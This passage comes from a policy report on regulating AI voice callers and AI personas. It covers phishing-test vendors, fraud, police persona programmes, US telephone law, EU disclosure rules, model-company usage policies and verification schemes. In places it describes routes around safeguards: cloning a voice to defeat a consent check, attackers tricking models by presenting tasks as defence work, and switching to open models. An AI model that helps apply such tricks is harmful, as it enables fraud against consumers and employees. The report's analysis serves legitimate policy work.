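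A testing firm could avoid paragraph 1 by using human testers. The Commission does not count it as direct interaction when human staff use an AI tool to help them talk to someone. A tester could therefore read out lines that an AI suggests, as long as they use their own voice. The same gap applies to workers in scam compounds who ask ChatGPT to draft their replies.

### AI voices in American telephone law

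The United States has no general disclosure duty like the one in Article 50. Its main federal rule on AI callers comes from the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, responded within weeks.

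The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that AI-generated voices are "artificial", because no person is speaking. Callers who use them therefore need the prior express consent of the person they call, except in emergencies or where an exemption applies. Telemarketers need this consent in writing. The FCC refused to exempt AI systems that are said to be equivalent to a live agent.

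Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024), a law firm commentary, corrects press reports that the FCC had banned AI calls. It notes that the ruling does not require consent for AI-written text. The ruling covers only calls that the AI starts, so it would not cover ATHR's usual method, in which the victim calls the thieves.

Whether an employer needs consent depends largely on which phone receives the call. The FCC has not ruled on calls that test staff, so the answers in this table are inferences.

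| Phone | Consent needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Office desk phone or help-desk line | Probably not | The rule covers homes, mobiles and certain special lines, such as emergency numbers |
| Company mobile | Yes, but the employer may be able to give it | The employer holds the account, although a court might look to the employee who uses the phone |
| Employee's own mobile | Yes, from the employee | The employer has no authority over the line |
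| Employee's home landline | Possibly not | The FCC exempts a few calls a month that contain no advertising |

An employee who gives the personnel department a phone number for emergencies or shift changes has hardly agreed to hear from a machine posing as a bank. An employer might still argue that this counts as consent, because the FCC has long treated giving out a number as permission for calls related to the reason for giving it. The person called can claim $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate, so a test that rang 500 personal mobiles without consent could cost $250,000 at the lower rate.

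Consent may not be enough, because FCC rules also require every artificial-voice message to begin by stating clearly who is responsible for the call. An AI caller would spoil the test by naming the testing firm, but opening with "this is the IT desk" would misstate who is responsible. CanIPhish's double opt-in would satisfy the consent rule but may not satisfy this one. A tester could argue that the rule protects consumers, not employees on a work exercise, but that argument is weaker when the call goes to an employee's private phone.

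According to the FDIC, a US bank regulator, Congress amended the TCPA in 2010 to ban manipulating caller ID. The ban applies only to callers who intend to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, so an authorised tester who displays the IT desk's number probably does not break it.

Under the TCPA, a US telephone law, a human tester who makes the same call with the same false story generally needs no consent, provided they dial the number themselves. The statute regulates the use of an artificial voice, while other laws cover the deception.

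The 2024 ruling has also been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. A judge could now decide that a responsive AI voice is not "artificial", though that seems unlikely because the FCC's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to say at the start of a call that the voice is AI-generated. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) supported this for any call in which people are expected to interact with the AI. It also wanted callers who copy a particular person's voice to get the recipient's consent to AI calls in that voice. Under such a rule, an employer could not use a manager's synthetic voice in a test call to an employee's mobile unless the employee had agreed to calls in that manager's synthetic voice.

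The FCC does not appear to have adopted a disclosure requirement. In January 2026 it postponed part of a rule on withdrawing consent until 31 January 2027. Until then, a caller may treat a request to stop one type of informational message as applying only to that type. A draft order the FCC prepared for September 2026 restated the basic consent requirement.

### State laws on bots

Some states have their own disclosure laws. California's, in force since July 2019, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone online about its artificial identity. The law applies only if the user also intends to deceive the person about the content of the conversation, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that it is a bot is not liable. The law covers websites and apps but not ordinary phone calls. It also does not cover a bot that only asks for a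 password, because that is neither a sale nor an appeal for votes.

Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, instead requires a business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it when the consumer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they tell the consumer that it is not.

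The three laws mainly protect customers and voters. An employer that tests its own staff is not selling them anything, so none of the laws clearly applies. The laws also do not restrict a police officer who uses an AI persona to talk to a suspect.

### Massive Blue and the police personas

The EU exempts police from its disclosure duty, and the Commission mentions an "AI-undercover agent" as a system that could qualify. American police need no exemption for products like Massive Blue's Overwatch, because no federal law requires them to disclose the AI.

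The documents that 404 Media published in April 2025 show what two customers in Arizona paid. Pinal County agreed to pay $360,000, from a state grant for fighting human trafficking, for up to 50 AI personas and round-the-clock monitoring of social media. Yuma County paid $10,000 for a trial in 2023 and did not renew, saying the product had not met its needs.

Massive Blue gave its personas detailed biographies. One was a 14-year-old boy, intended to attract adults looking for children. Another was a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman interested in activism. The targets included protesters as well as suspected traffickers. By summer 2024 there were still no known arrests. Police said they could not give details without endangering investigations.

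The case for the child persona is reasonable. Officers already pose as children online to catch predators, and a suspect who learned at the start that the child was an AI would leave. One officer can hold only a few such conversations at once, and reading them is distressing. Software could handle the early messages and alert an officer when someone proposed a meeting or sent an illegal image. The absence of arrests by mid-2024 doesn't prove the idea is unsound, since trafficking investigations can take years.

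American courts generally let police deceive suspects in this way without a warrant. In 1966 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, does not protect someone who mistakenly trusts a government informer. When judges developed this rule, each deception took up a person's time, which limited how many people the police could befriend. Fifty AI personas running day and night remove much of that limit, and police do not need a judge to approve their choice of targets.

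Automation also increases the risk of entrapment, in which officials induce someone to commit a crime they were not otherwise disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent 26 months writing to a Nebraska farmer under the names of invented organisations before he ordered illegal pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government approached him. Officials could use AI personas to keep up that kind of pressure on hundreds of people with little effort.

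The case for using personas on protesters is much weaker. Protest is lawful, and the documents describe a category of people rather than individual suspects. A persona that befriends activists collects information about their politics and friendships whether or not anyone has broken the law. People may also stop talking freely if they suspect that a new member is police software.

The EU exception is stricter on this point. A law must authorise the deception and state its purposes and circumstances, with safeguards for other people. The law need not name the AI product, so police could rely on a general law on undercover work. The Commission adds that rules on documenting and disclosing evidence still apply. Article 5's ban on manipulation has no equivalent exception for police, so using a persona to press a vulnerable person into a crime might still be illegal.

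Police could disclose their use of personas after an investigation without ruining it. Prosecutors could tell a defendant that the other party was an AI and hand over the full conversation, including the instructions the AI received. Departments could also publish yearly totals of personas, people contacted, arrests and convictions. Without such figures, the public can judge the $360,000 contract only by the vendor's promises and Yuma County's decision, which is the one published assessment from a customer.

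### What a duty to disclose can achieve

Article 50 makes it easier to act against a careless vendor than the FTC's knowledge test does, because the FTC's test requires investigators to show that a supplier knew or should have known of its customer's fraud. An EU authority only has to call the product and ask whether it is human. If a general-purpose voice agent denies being an AI, its provider has probably broken the rule, whatever its customers use it for.

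Such a duty could also hinder thieves who rent lawful services. If the provider builds in a disclosure that customers cannot switch off, an impostor has to bypass it or go elsewhere. Going elsewhere is not difficult, because Article 50 covers complete open-source systems but not separate open-source components, so people who publish a speech model or a telephone connector do not have to build in disclosure. Whoever combines the components becomes the provider and takes on the duty. The duty formally applies to criminals too, since the guidelines treat an activity as professional if it brings regular economic gain, but ATHR's sellers will not comply.

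An agent can disclose that it is an AI and still commit fraud. As banks adopt AI assistants, a thief's agent could open with "I am your bank's AI assistant", admitting that it is an AI but lying about who it works for. Customers used to such calls might find this reassuring. A duty to say who is responsible for the call, as the FCC requires and the Commission expects of AI agents, addresses the more important lie, although thieves will also lie about who is responsible.

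Disclosure could also make undisclosed AI callers more convincing. If lawful AI callers always announce themselves, people may assume that a caller who doesn't is human.

Telephone companies are easier to identify than callers. After the New Hampshire calls, the FCC fined the political consultant behind them $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. The FCC (2026) has since proposed stricter entry requirements for its Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. If the FCC removes a company from the database, that company can no longer take part in US phone networks. The threat of removal gives phone companies a reason to refuse a suspicious customer, whether or not the customer's calls disclose that the voice is an AI.

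## Options for regulating deceptive agent services, compared on one example

Governments have intervened at several points, from the export of software to what an AI caller must say. They know more about the results of some interventions than of others.

| Case | What it controls | What triggers the duty | Who is exempt | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar entries on intrusion software, 2013 | Tools and technical knowledge for making or directing intrusion software | Sending them abroad | Since 2017, people reporting flaws or responding to incidents; License Exception ACE covers more in the US | Charges against FinFisher's managers; some lost research; effect on total trade unknown |
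| US measures against NSO and Intellexa, from 2021 | Named companies and people | Supplying them or dealing with them | Anyone with a government licence | Moody's warned that NSO might default; Intellexa kept operating |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Access to two AI models | Access by any foreign national | At first nobody, then approved users of Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both models within hours; the last controls ended after 18 days |
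| Singapore's licence, 2022 | Sale of penetration tests, including social engineering | Selling or advertising tests in Singapore | In-house and unpaid testers | No published figures on quality or misuse |
| British and US laws on pretexting | Obtaining personal records by deception or without consent | Obtaining, buying or selling the records | Banks testing themselves (US); anyone with the record holder's consent (UK) | Convictions, often with small fines; size of the trade unknown |
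| FTC supplier liability | Giving others the means to deceive consumers | Deceptive material, an inherently deceptive product, or knowledge | Most suppliers of products with legitimate uses | The FTC banned Rytr's review feature, then lifted the ban |
| Pall Mall texts, 2025 and 2026 | Conduct of governments and hacking firms | A government's voluntary endorsement | Governments that do not sign | No known refusal of a contract or licence |
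| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, 2026 | Design of AI systems that talk to people | Selling or using a system in the EU | Crime-fighting systems that the law authorises; research | Too recent to measure |

Officials can also ask a company to restrict a product. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that OpenAI did so at the administration's request, and that OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

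### One firm and three orders

Suppose a company called Marlow Voice rents out an AI caller through its website. The software runs on Marlow's computers, but Marlow gets the language model, the synthetic voices and the telephone lines from three other companies. A client's administrator chooses a goal, describes the false identity the AI will use and uploads a list of phone numbers.

Real products work in much the same way. Brightside's *Best Vishing Simulation Software in 2026* describes ready-made goals for an AI caller, including credit card verification and "SSN harvesting" (collecting Social Security numbers). An administrator can upload one or two minutes of an executive's speech, and the caller will then use a copy of that voice in a live conversation.

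Marlow's first order comes from a bank that wants to test 500 employees with a call about passkeys, and the bank's head of security has signed an authorisation. Two weeks later, someone logs into the bank's account with Marlow, uploads the phone numbers of 3,000 of the bank's customers, and instructs the AI caller to say it is from the fraud department and ask for a six-digit code. This person may be a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen password. The last order is from a foreign ministry, which wants 40 false personas to befriend the government's critics on social media for a year and says the purpose is to prevent extremism.

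The table covers six ways to regulate Marlow. Two of them, liability based on knowledge and mandatory vetting, resemble rules that the FTC and the FCC have proposed. The other four designs and all the outcomes for Marlow are hypothetical extensions of the cases above.

| Option | What the rule must define | Whose consent counts | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export listing | The software, and whether online access is an export | The exporting government's | Export licensing offices |
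| Seller's licence | The services that need a licence | The client's | A cybersecurity regulator |
| Liability based on knowledge | What gives a supplier reason to know of fraud | The tested organisation's, as a defence | Consumer agencies and prosecutors |
| Mandatory vetting | Proof of authorisation, and which logs to keep | That of the organisation whose staff receive the calls | A regulator that can inspect sellers |
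| Ban on open sale, or on marketing for fraud | Approved buyers, or what counts as advertising fraud | Nobody's, unless the ban makes an exception | Police and consumer agencies |
| Industry code | Good conduct, in terms that sellers accept | Whoever the code names | Clients, by refusing to buy |

### An export listing or a seller's licence

An export listing would matter most for the ministry's order. Marlow would have to apply for a licence, and an official could ask whom the personas would befriend and refuse if the targets were exiled journalists. The two orders from the bank's account might not involve an export, since the bank and its customers may be in Marlow's own country.

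The entry would be difficult to write. "Software that converses under a false identity" would cover a shop's customer-service agent with an invented human name. An entry limited to software specially designed to obtain passwords would not cover the ministry's use, because the ministry wants information about people's friendships and opinions. The entry would also have to treat online access as an export, which BIS has usually declined to do.

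Testing firms with foreign clients would have to classify their products and wait for licences. Researchers would face some of this work and delay too if the entry covered private exchanges of code. The ministry could still buy from a seller in a country without the control, or have its own programmers connect an open-weight model to 40 social media accounts.

A licence like Singapore's would cover the staff test. Marlow would record the bank's name and the date, but Singapore's current conditions would not require it to check whose numbers the account later uploaded, so the calls to customers could go ahead. The licence would not cover the personas because they do not test anyone's cybersecurity.

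A regulator could improve the licence by requiring Marlow to ring only numbers that the client has listed and shown to be its own, to discard captured passwords and to tell each employee afterwards that the call was a test. To cover the ministry's order, the licence would have to extend to paid deception of any kind, which might also catch mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to check a shop's service. The fees and paperwork would burden freelance testers most. ATHR's sellers would not apply for a licence, and someone who built an AI caller for their own frauds would not be selling a service.

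### Liability or vetting

Suppose that Marlow's system starts calling the bank's customers at nine in the morning, makes all 3,000 calls within an hour, and succeeds with one in a hundred. By ten, 30 customers have given away a code. When the bank complains at noon, Marlow learns of the fraud and would be liable from then on if it let the account continue, but the thief has already finished.

A liability rule could still have prevented the calls by making Marlow watch for signs of fraud. Before nine, the account had added 3,000 numbers, changed the caller's identity and begun asking for codes. A court might well decide that this gave Marlow reason to know of the fraud. The civil penalties in the FTC's 2024 proposal on suppliers would make ignoring such signs expensive.

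This option barely burdens honest testers, because an authorised test creates no liability. Its main defect is that it can discourage vendors from looking at their own logs. It would also probably not cover the ministry's order, since the FTC's powers concern commerce and the personas sell nothing. The publisher of an open model usually doesn't know who downloads it, so it has no reason to know of a particular fraud. The person who builds an AI caller from that model would be liable, but investigators would have to find them.

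Mandatory vetting would require checks on customers before the first call. The FCC's proposal of 30 April 2026 is a useful model, although it concerns phone companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) explains that companies whose customers originate calls would have to collect and verify each customer's name, address and other details before starting service. The FCC would penalize violations per call. It also asked whether to shield companies that use effective automated systems to check customers and prevent illegal calls. According to DLA Piper's *FCC seeks more prescriptive “know your customer” obligations for originating providers* (2026), phone companies would keep the information for four years after a customer left and verify it again if warning signs appeared.

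A similar rule for deceptive agents could require Marlow to do the following:

1. Find the bank in a public register and ring back on a published number, in case the authorisation is a forgery.
2. Get a signature from someone with authority over both the login system and the telephone lines. If a contractor runs the help desk, the contractor signs too.
3. Restrict the account to the numbers, pretexts and dates in the authorisation, and verify that the numbers belong to the bank's staff.
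4. Keep the authorisation, the instructions to the AI caller and a list of calls for several years, but delete recordings within weeks unless someone complains.
5. Suspend the account if anyone changes the numbers or the pretext, until the bank confirms the change through a separate channel.

The staff test would go ahead after perhaps a day or two of checks. Marlow's software would not ring the 3,000 customers, even if the thief had the administrator's password. Of the other options, only a licence that imposed the same conditions would reliably stop those calls before they began.

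Vetting alone would not settle whether to allow the ministry's order, because the ministry is who it claims to be and its officials have signed the request. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a buyer can authorise deception of anyone other than its own staff. They could ban all such orders, or allow them only for police with a court's permission.

Under this option, a small charity that can now set up a test in minutes might wait days. Marlow would also have to protect its logs, which show who gave away a password, as carefully as the passwords themselves. A criminal could form a company and list the intended victims as employees, which is why Marlow would have to verify the numbers independently. Vetting would not stop a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer, because no vendor is involved.

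### A ban on sales or an industry code

A government could ban open sale and let only approved kinds of organisation buy the service. The bank would qualify and could test its staff. But the ban would not cover calls made after the sale, so the thief could still use the bank's approved account. The ministry might qualify as well, unless the list of approved buyers excluded foreign governments.

Approved lists tend to be short. *Policy Pulse* reports that Britain's planned legal defence for security researchers would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. An equally strict sales ban could leave most independent testers unable to buy what a large bank can.

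A ban on marketing for fraud would be cheaper for honest firms, and British law already makes it a crime to offer a product knowing that it is designed for fraud. However, an advertisement's wording is poor evidence of how the seller expects customers to use the product. Brightside sells staff tests and offers "SSN harvesting" as a goal, but a criminal seller could use the same phrase. Investigators would need to look at the seller's other conduct, such as whether it takes a share of stolen money. Marlow advertises only lawful tests, so the ban would not affect any of its three orders. Criminal sellers would advertise in private channels, and people who share open models usually don't advertise.

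An industry code would probably follow the Pall Mall guidelines and ask sellers to vet customers, monitor use and stop serving abusers. It could also make existing good practice standard. Brightside says that it logs every administrator action and that its competitors Jericho Security and KnowBe4 reserve full logs for customers on more expensive plans. Brightside wrote this comparison to sell its own product, but buyers can check the logging features themselves. Brightside also waits at least three months before reusing a sender's domain against the same employee.

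Under a code, the bank could refuse to hire Marlow unless Marlow had signed, and could complain if Marlow failed to stop the calls to the bank's customers. The ministry would have no reason to ask for a signature. If Marlow accepted the ministry's money despite having signed, the worst consequence might be expulsion from a trade association. Complying would cost large vendors little, but thieves and users of open models would not join.

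### What the model companies forbid

Marlow's suppliers already have their own rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers from impersonating people or organisations, or creating fake personas, to convince others that they are dealing with a human. It also forbids phishing, social engineering and the sale of tools for deceptive campaigns. These rules clearly prohibit the calls to the bank's customers. They also prohibit the ministry's personas, although Anthropic may agree different terms with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

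The policy is less clear about the staff test. It permits security testing "with the authorization of the system owner", but that exception appears in the section on breaking into computers and networks. The sections on fraud and fake personas also prohibit parts of such a test but contain no equivalent exception. The system owner's permission therefore may not be enough, because the person on the telephone is not the system. License Exception ACE fits these calls badly for the same reason. Anthropic also requires AI agents that deal directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI. If the bank's employees count as outside users, the disclosure would give the test away.

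OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". They also prohibit using a person's voice without consent in a way that could confuse listeners about whether it is real. The ministry would need OpenAI's approval, because the policies require it for national security, law enforcement and intelligence work. OpenAI can grant particular partners exceptions case by case, and Marlow could ask for one. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* has a narrower rule, against impersonation "without consent or legal right". Under that rule, a manager could consent to a test using their name, but a courier company that knew nothing of the test would not have consented.

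Companies enforce these rules largely by closing accounts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reported that over three months the company had disrupted fraud networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and impersonation. OpenAI acted after the networks had begun using its service, and a count of closed accounts would not show how many it missed. Gressel and colleagues found daily use of ChatGPT in scam compounds, which suggests that OpenAI missed many.

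### Verified access for security professionals

OpenAI and Anthropic block some hacking requests by default and relax the blocks for customers who pass checks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, has three levels:

| Level | Work it permits | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals |
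| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one strong credential in its own name, such as CREST accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. By default, Anthropic keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, though some organisations can get an exemption.

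These checks are the closest existing equivalent to mandatory vetting, but they would not suit Marlow. Approval covers work on a customer's own organisation, and the customer must apply separately for each service it provides to clients. Anthropic accepts applications from firms whose own staff operate the model and give clients only finished, reviewed results. It does not yet accept products that clients can instruct directly, as Marlow's clients do. Even if Marlow's staff took over every campaign, they could not review what an AI caller said to an employee before the employee heard it.

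OpenAI runs a similar programme, Daybreak, with a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI checks applicants' government identity documents through the identity company Persona, along with signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Individuals must also protect the account with a physical security key. Such a key would make a stolen password much less useful and would have helped the bank in the example.

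Daybreak customers may not build their access into products for others. Approved partners can use the model in client work under a separate scheme, which OpenAI expanded in August 2026. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners including Accenture, IBM, PwC and the testing firm NCC Group. Safeguards can include a defined scope, logging and human oversight, and the client never gets direct access to the model.

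Neither programme authorises deception. Anthropic adjusts only its cybersecurity safeguards and applies the rest of its policy in full. OpenAI's Daybreak terms define abuse as compromising an information system without proper authorisation, which doesn't cover a caller who persuades someone to wire money. A thief who only needs a model to hold a persuasive conversation has no reason to apply to either programme, because ordinary models can already do that.

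The companies have published little about how well the checks work, and there are no public figures for how many criminals they have turned away or how many approved users have abused their access. More is known about honest users who were wrongly refused or removed. Anthropic said in an earlier guide to the programme, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its verification process, then apologised and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Five researchers had told TechCrunch about losing access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*.

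### Whether private firms should decide who does security work

These programmes give a few companies power over a profession. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In Singapore, a licensed tester would get 14 days to respond before losing the licence. OpenAI also sells its own security products, so it may be judging applications from competitors. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, treats the restrictions as part of a growing pattern in which AI companies control, on security grounds, who can use their models.

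Defenders say that restrictions meant for malicious hackers already hinder their work protecting networks, as OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports. Security professionals objected even more strongly in June 2026, when the government itself restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an export order. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the order.

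The companies can reasonably answer that accepting every applicant's description of the job would help attackers. In July 2026 the journalists Soni and Singh reported that attackers in recent breaches had tricked AI models by presenting the task as legitimate defence work. A company can respond to a new trick much faster than a legislature can. Rejected applicants can also go elsewhere. Soni and Singh found that the restrictions were helping Chinese open models such as GLM-5.2, which perform nearly as well as American models and cost less.

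That alternative weakens the restrictions as well as the complaint, since criminals can download the same models. But it does not excuse arbitrary decisions, because an honest tester may have clients who refuse to let a Chinese model handle their data. A law could let the company make the initial decision but require written reasons, a deadline and an appeal to someone outside the company. The stakes are lower for AI test calls than for research on software flaws, because a testing firm that loses access to the best model can use an older one or hire people to make the calls.

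### Consent checks by voice-cloning companies

Marlow's voice supplier could require proof that a person agreed to have their voice copied. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies with recordings of one of its employees and concluded that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, March 2025). IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) and NBC Miami give the results by company.

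| Company | Check in the 2025 test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The customer ticks a box or makes a similar declaration | No real obstacle |
| Resemble AI | The speaker records audio in real time | The testers played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | The speaker reads out a consent statement | Harder to fake, but possible with a clone from another service |

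A consent check at one company is not enough if other companies have weaker ones. A thief can clone the voice on a service that only requires ticking a box, have the clone read Descript's consent statement, and use that recording to pass Descript's check.

The test is more than a year and a half old, and some of the companies may have improved. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that ElevenLabs had partnered with Reality Defender, which detects synthetic audio. Detection can help a bank or phone company recognise a cloned voice, but it does not show whether the speaker consented to the cloning.

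Consumer Reports recommended a technical check of the speaker's consent and stronger enforcement, and thought that products with minimal safeguards might already violate consumer protection law. For Marlow's staff test, a supplier could ask the manager to read a randomly chosen sentence and confirm their consent on a separate channel, which would take a minute or two. This check would not stop the calls to the bank's customers, because they don't know what anyone in the fraud department sounds like and a stock voice would deceive them equally well.

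### Caller checks by phone companies

Marlow's third supplier carries the calls. American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that originates a call digitally signs it. An A-level signature means the company knows the customer and has confirmed the customer's right to use the number shown. B means it knows the customer but has not confirmed that right, and C means it cannot vouch for either the customer or the right to use the number.

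TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts coverage at 54.8%, so a large share of calls still arrived without a usable signature. The signatures are also unreliable. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) reports that the phone companies that signed the most robocalls gave almost all of them an A. In August they gave most of them an A and 27% a C. TransNexus sells software for this system, and not every robocall is illegal. But TNS, another company in the business, also found that an A had become weaker evidence of a legitimate call, which it blamed on tricks by fraudsters and poor signing by smaller phone companies.

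A caller can lie even when the call's signature is accurate. The FCC allows a business to display its main number when it calls from another line, so the bank could let Marlow display the IT desk's number during the staff test. If that permission remained on the account when the thief logged in, the thief's calls to customers could display the bank's own number and carry an A-level attestation.

Better vetting would have to deal with this. Phone companies must already take "affirmative, effective" measures to know their customers, but the FCC says that some do too little. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that the industry urges caution about stricter duties. It also reports that earlier measures reduced some falsification of phone numbers but did not stop scam calls, especially those from overseas or those that pass through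 chains of number resellers. In such a chain, a phone company may know only the reseller, who may know Marlow, who knows the bank.

Phone companies may nevertheless be able to stop thieves who bypass the model and voice companies. A thief can run an open-weight model and an open speech model on a private computer, but still needs a phone number to call a victim or, like ATHR's customers, to receive the victim's call. The phone company can refuse service or disconnect the line. It has no such chance with the ministry's personas, or with romance-baiting on WhatsApp, where the whole deception takes place in messages and only the platform can close the account.
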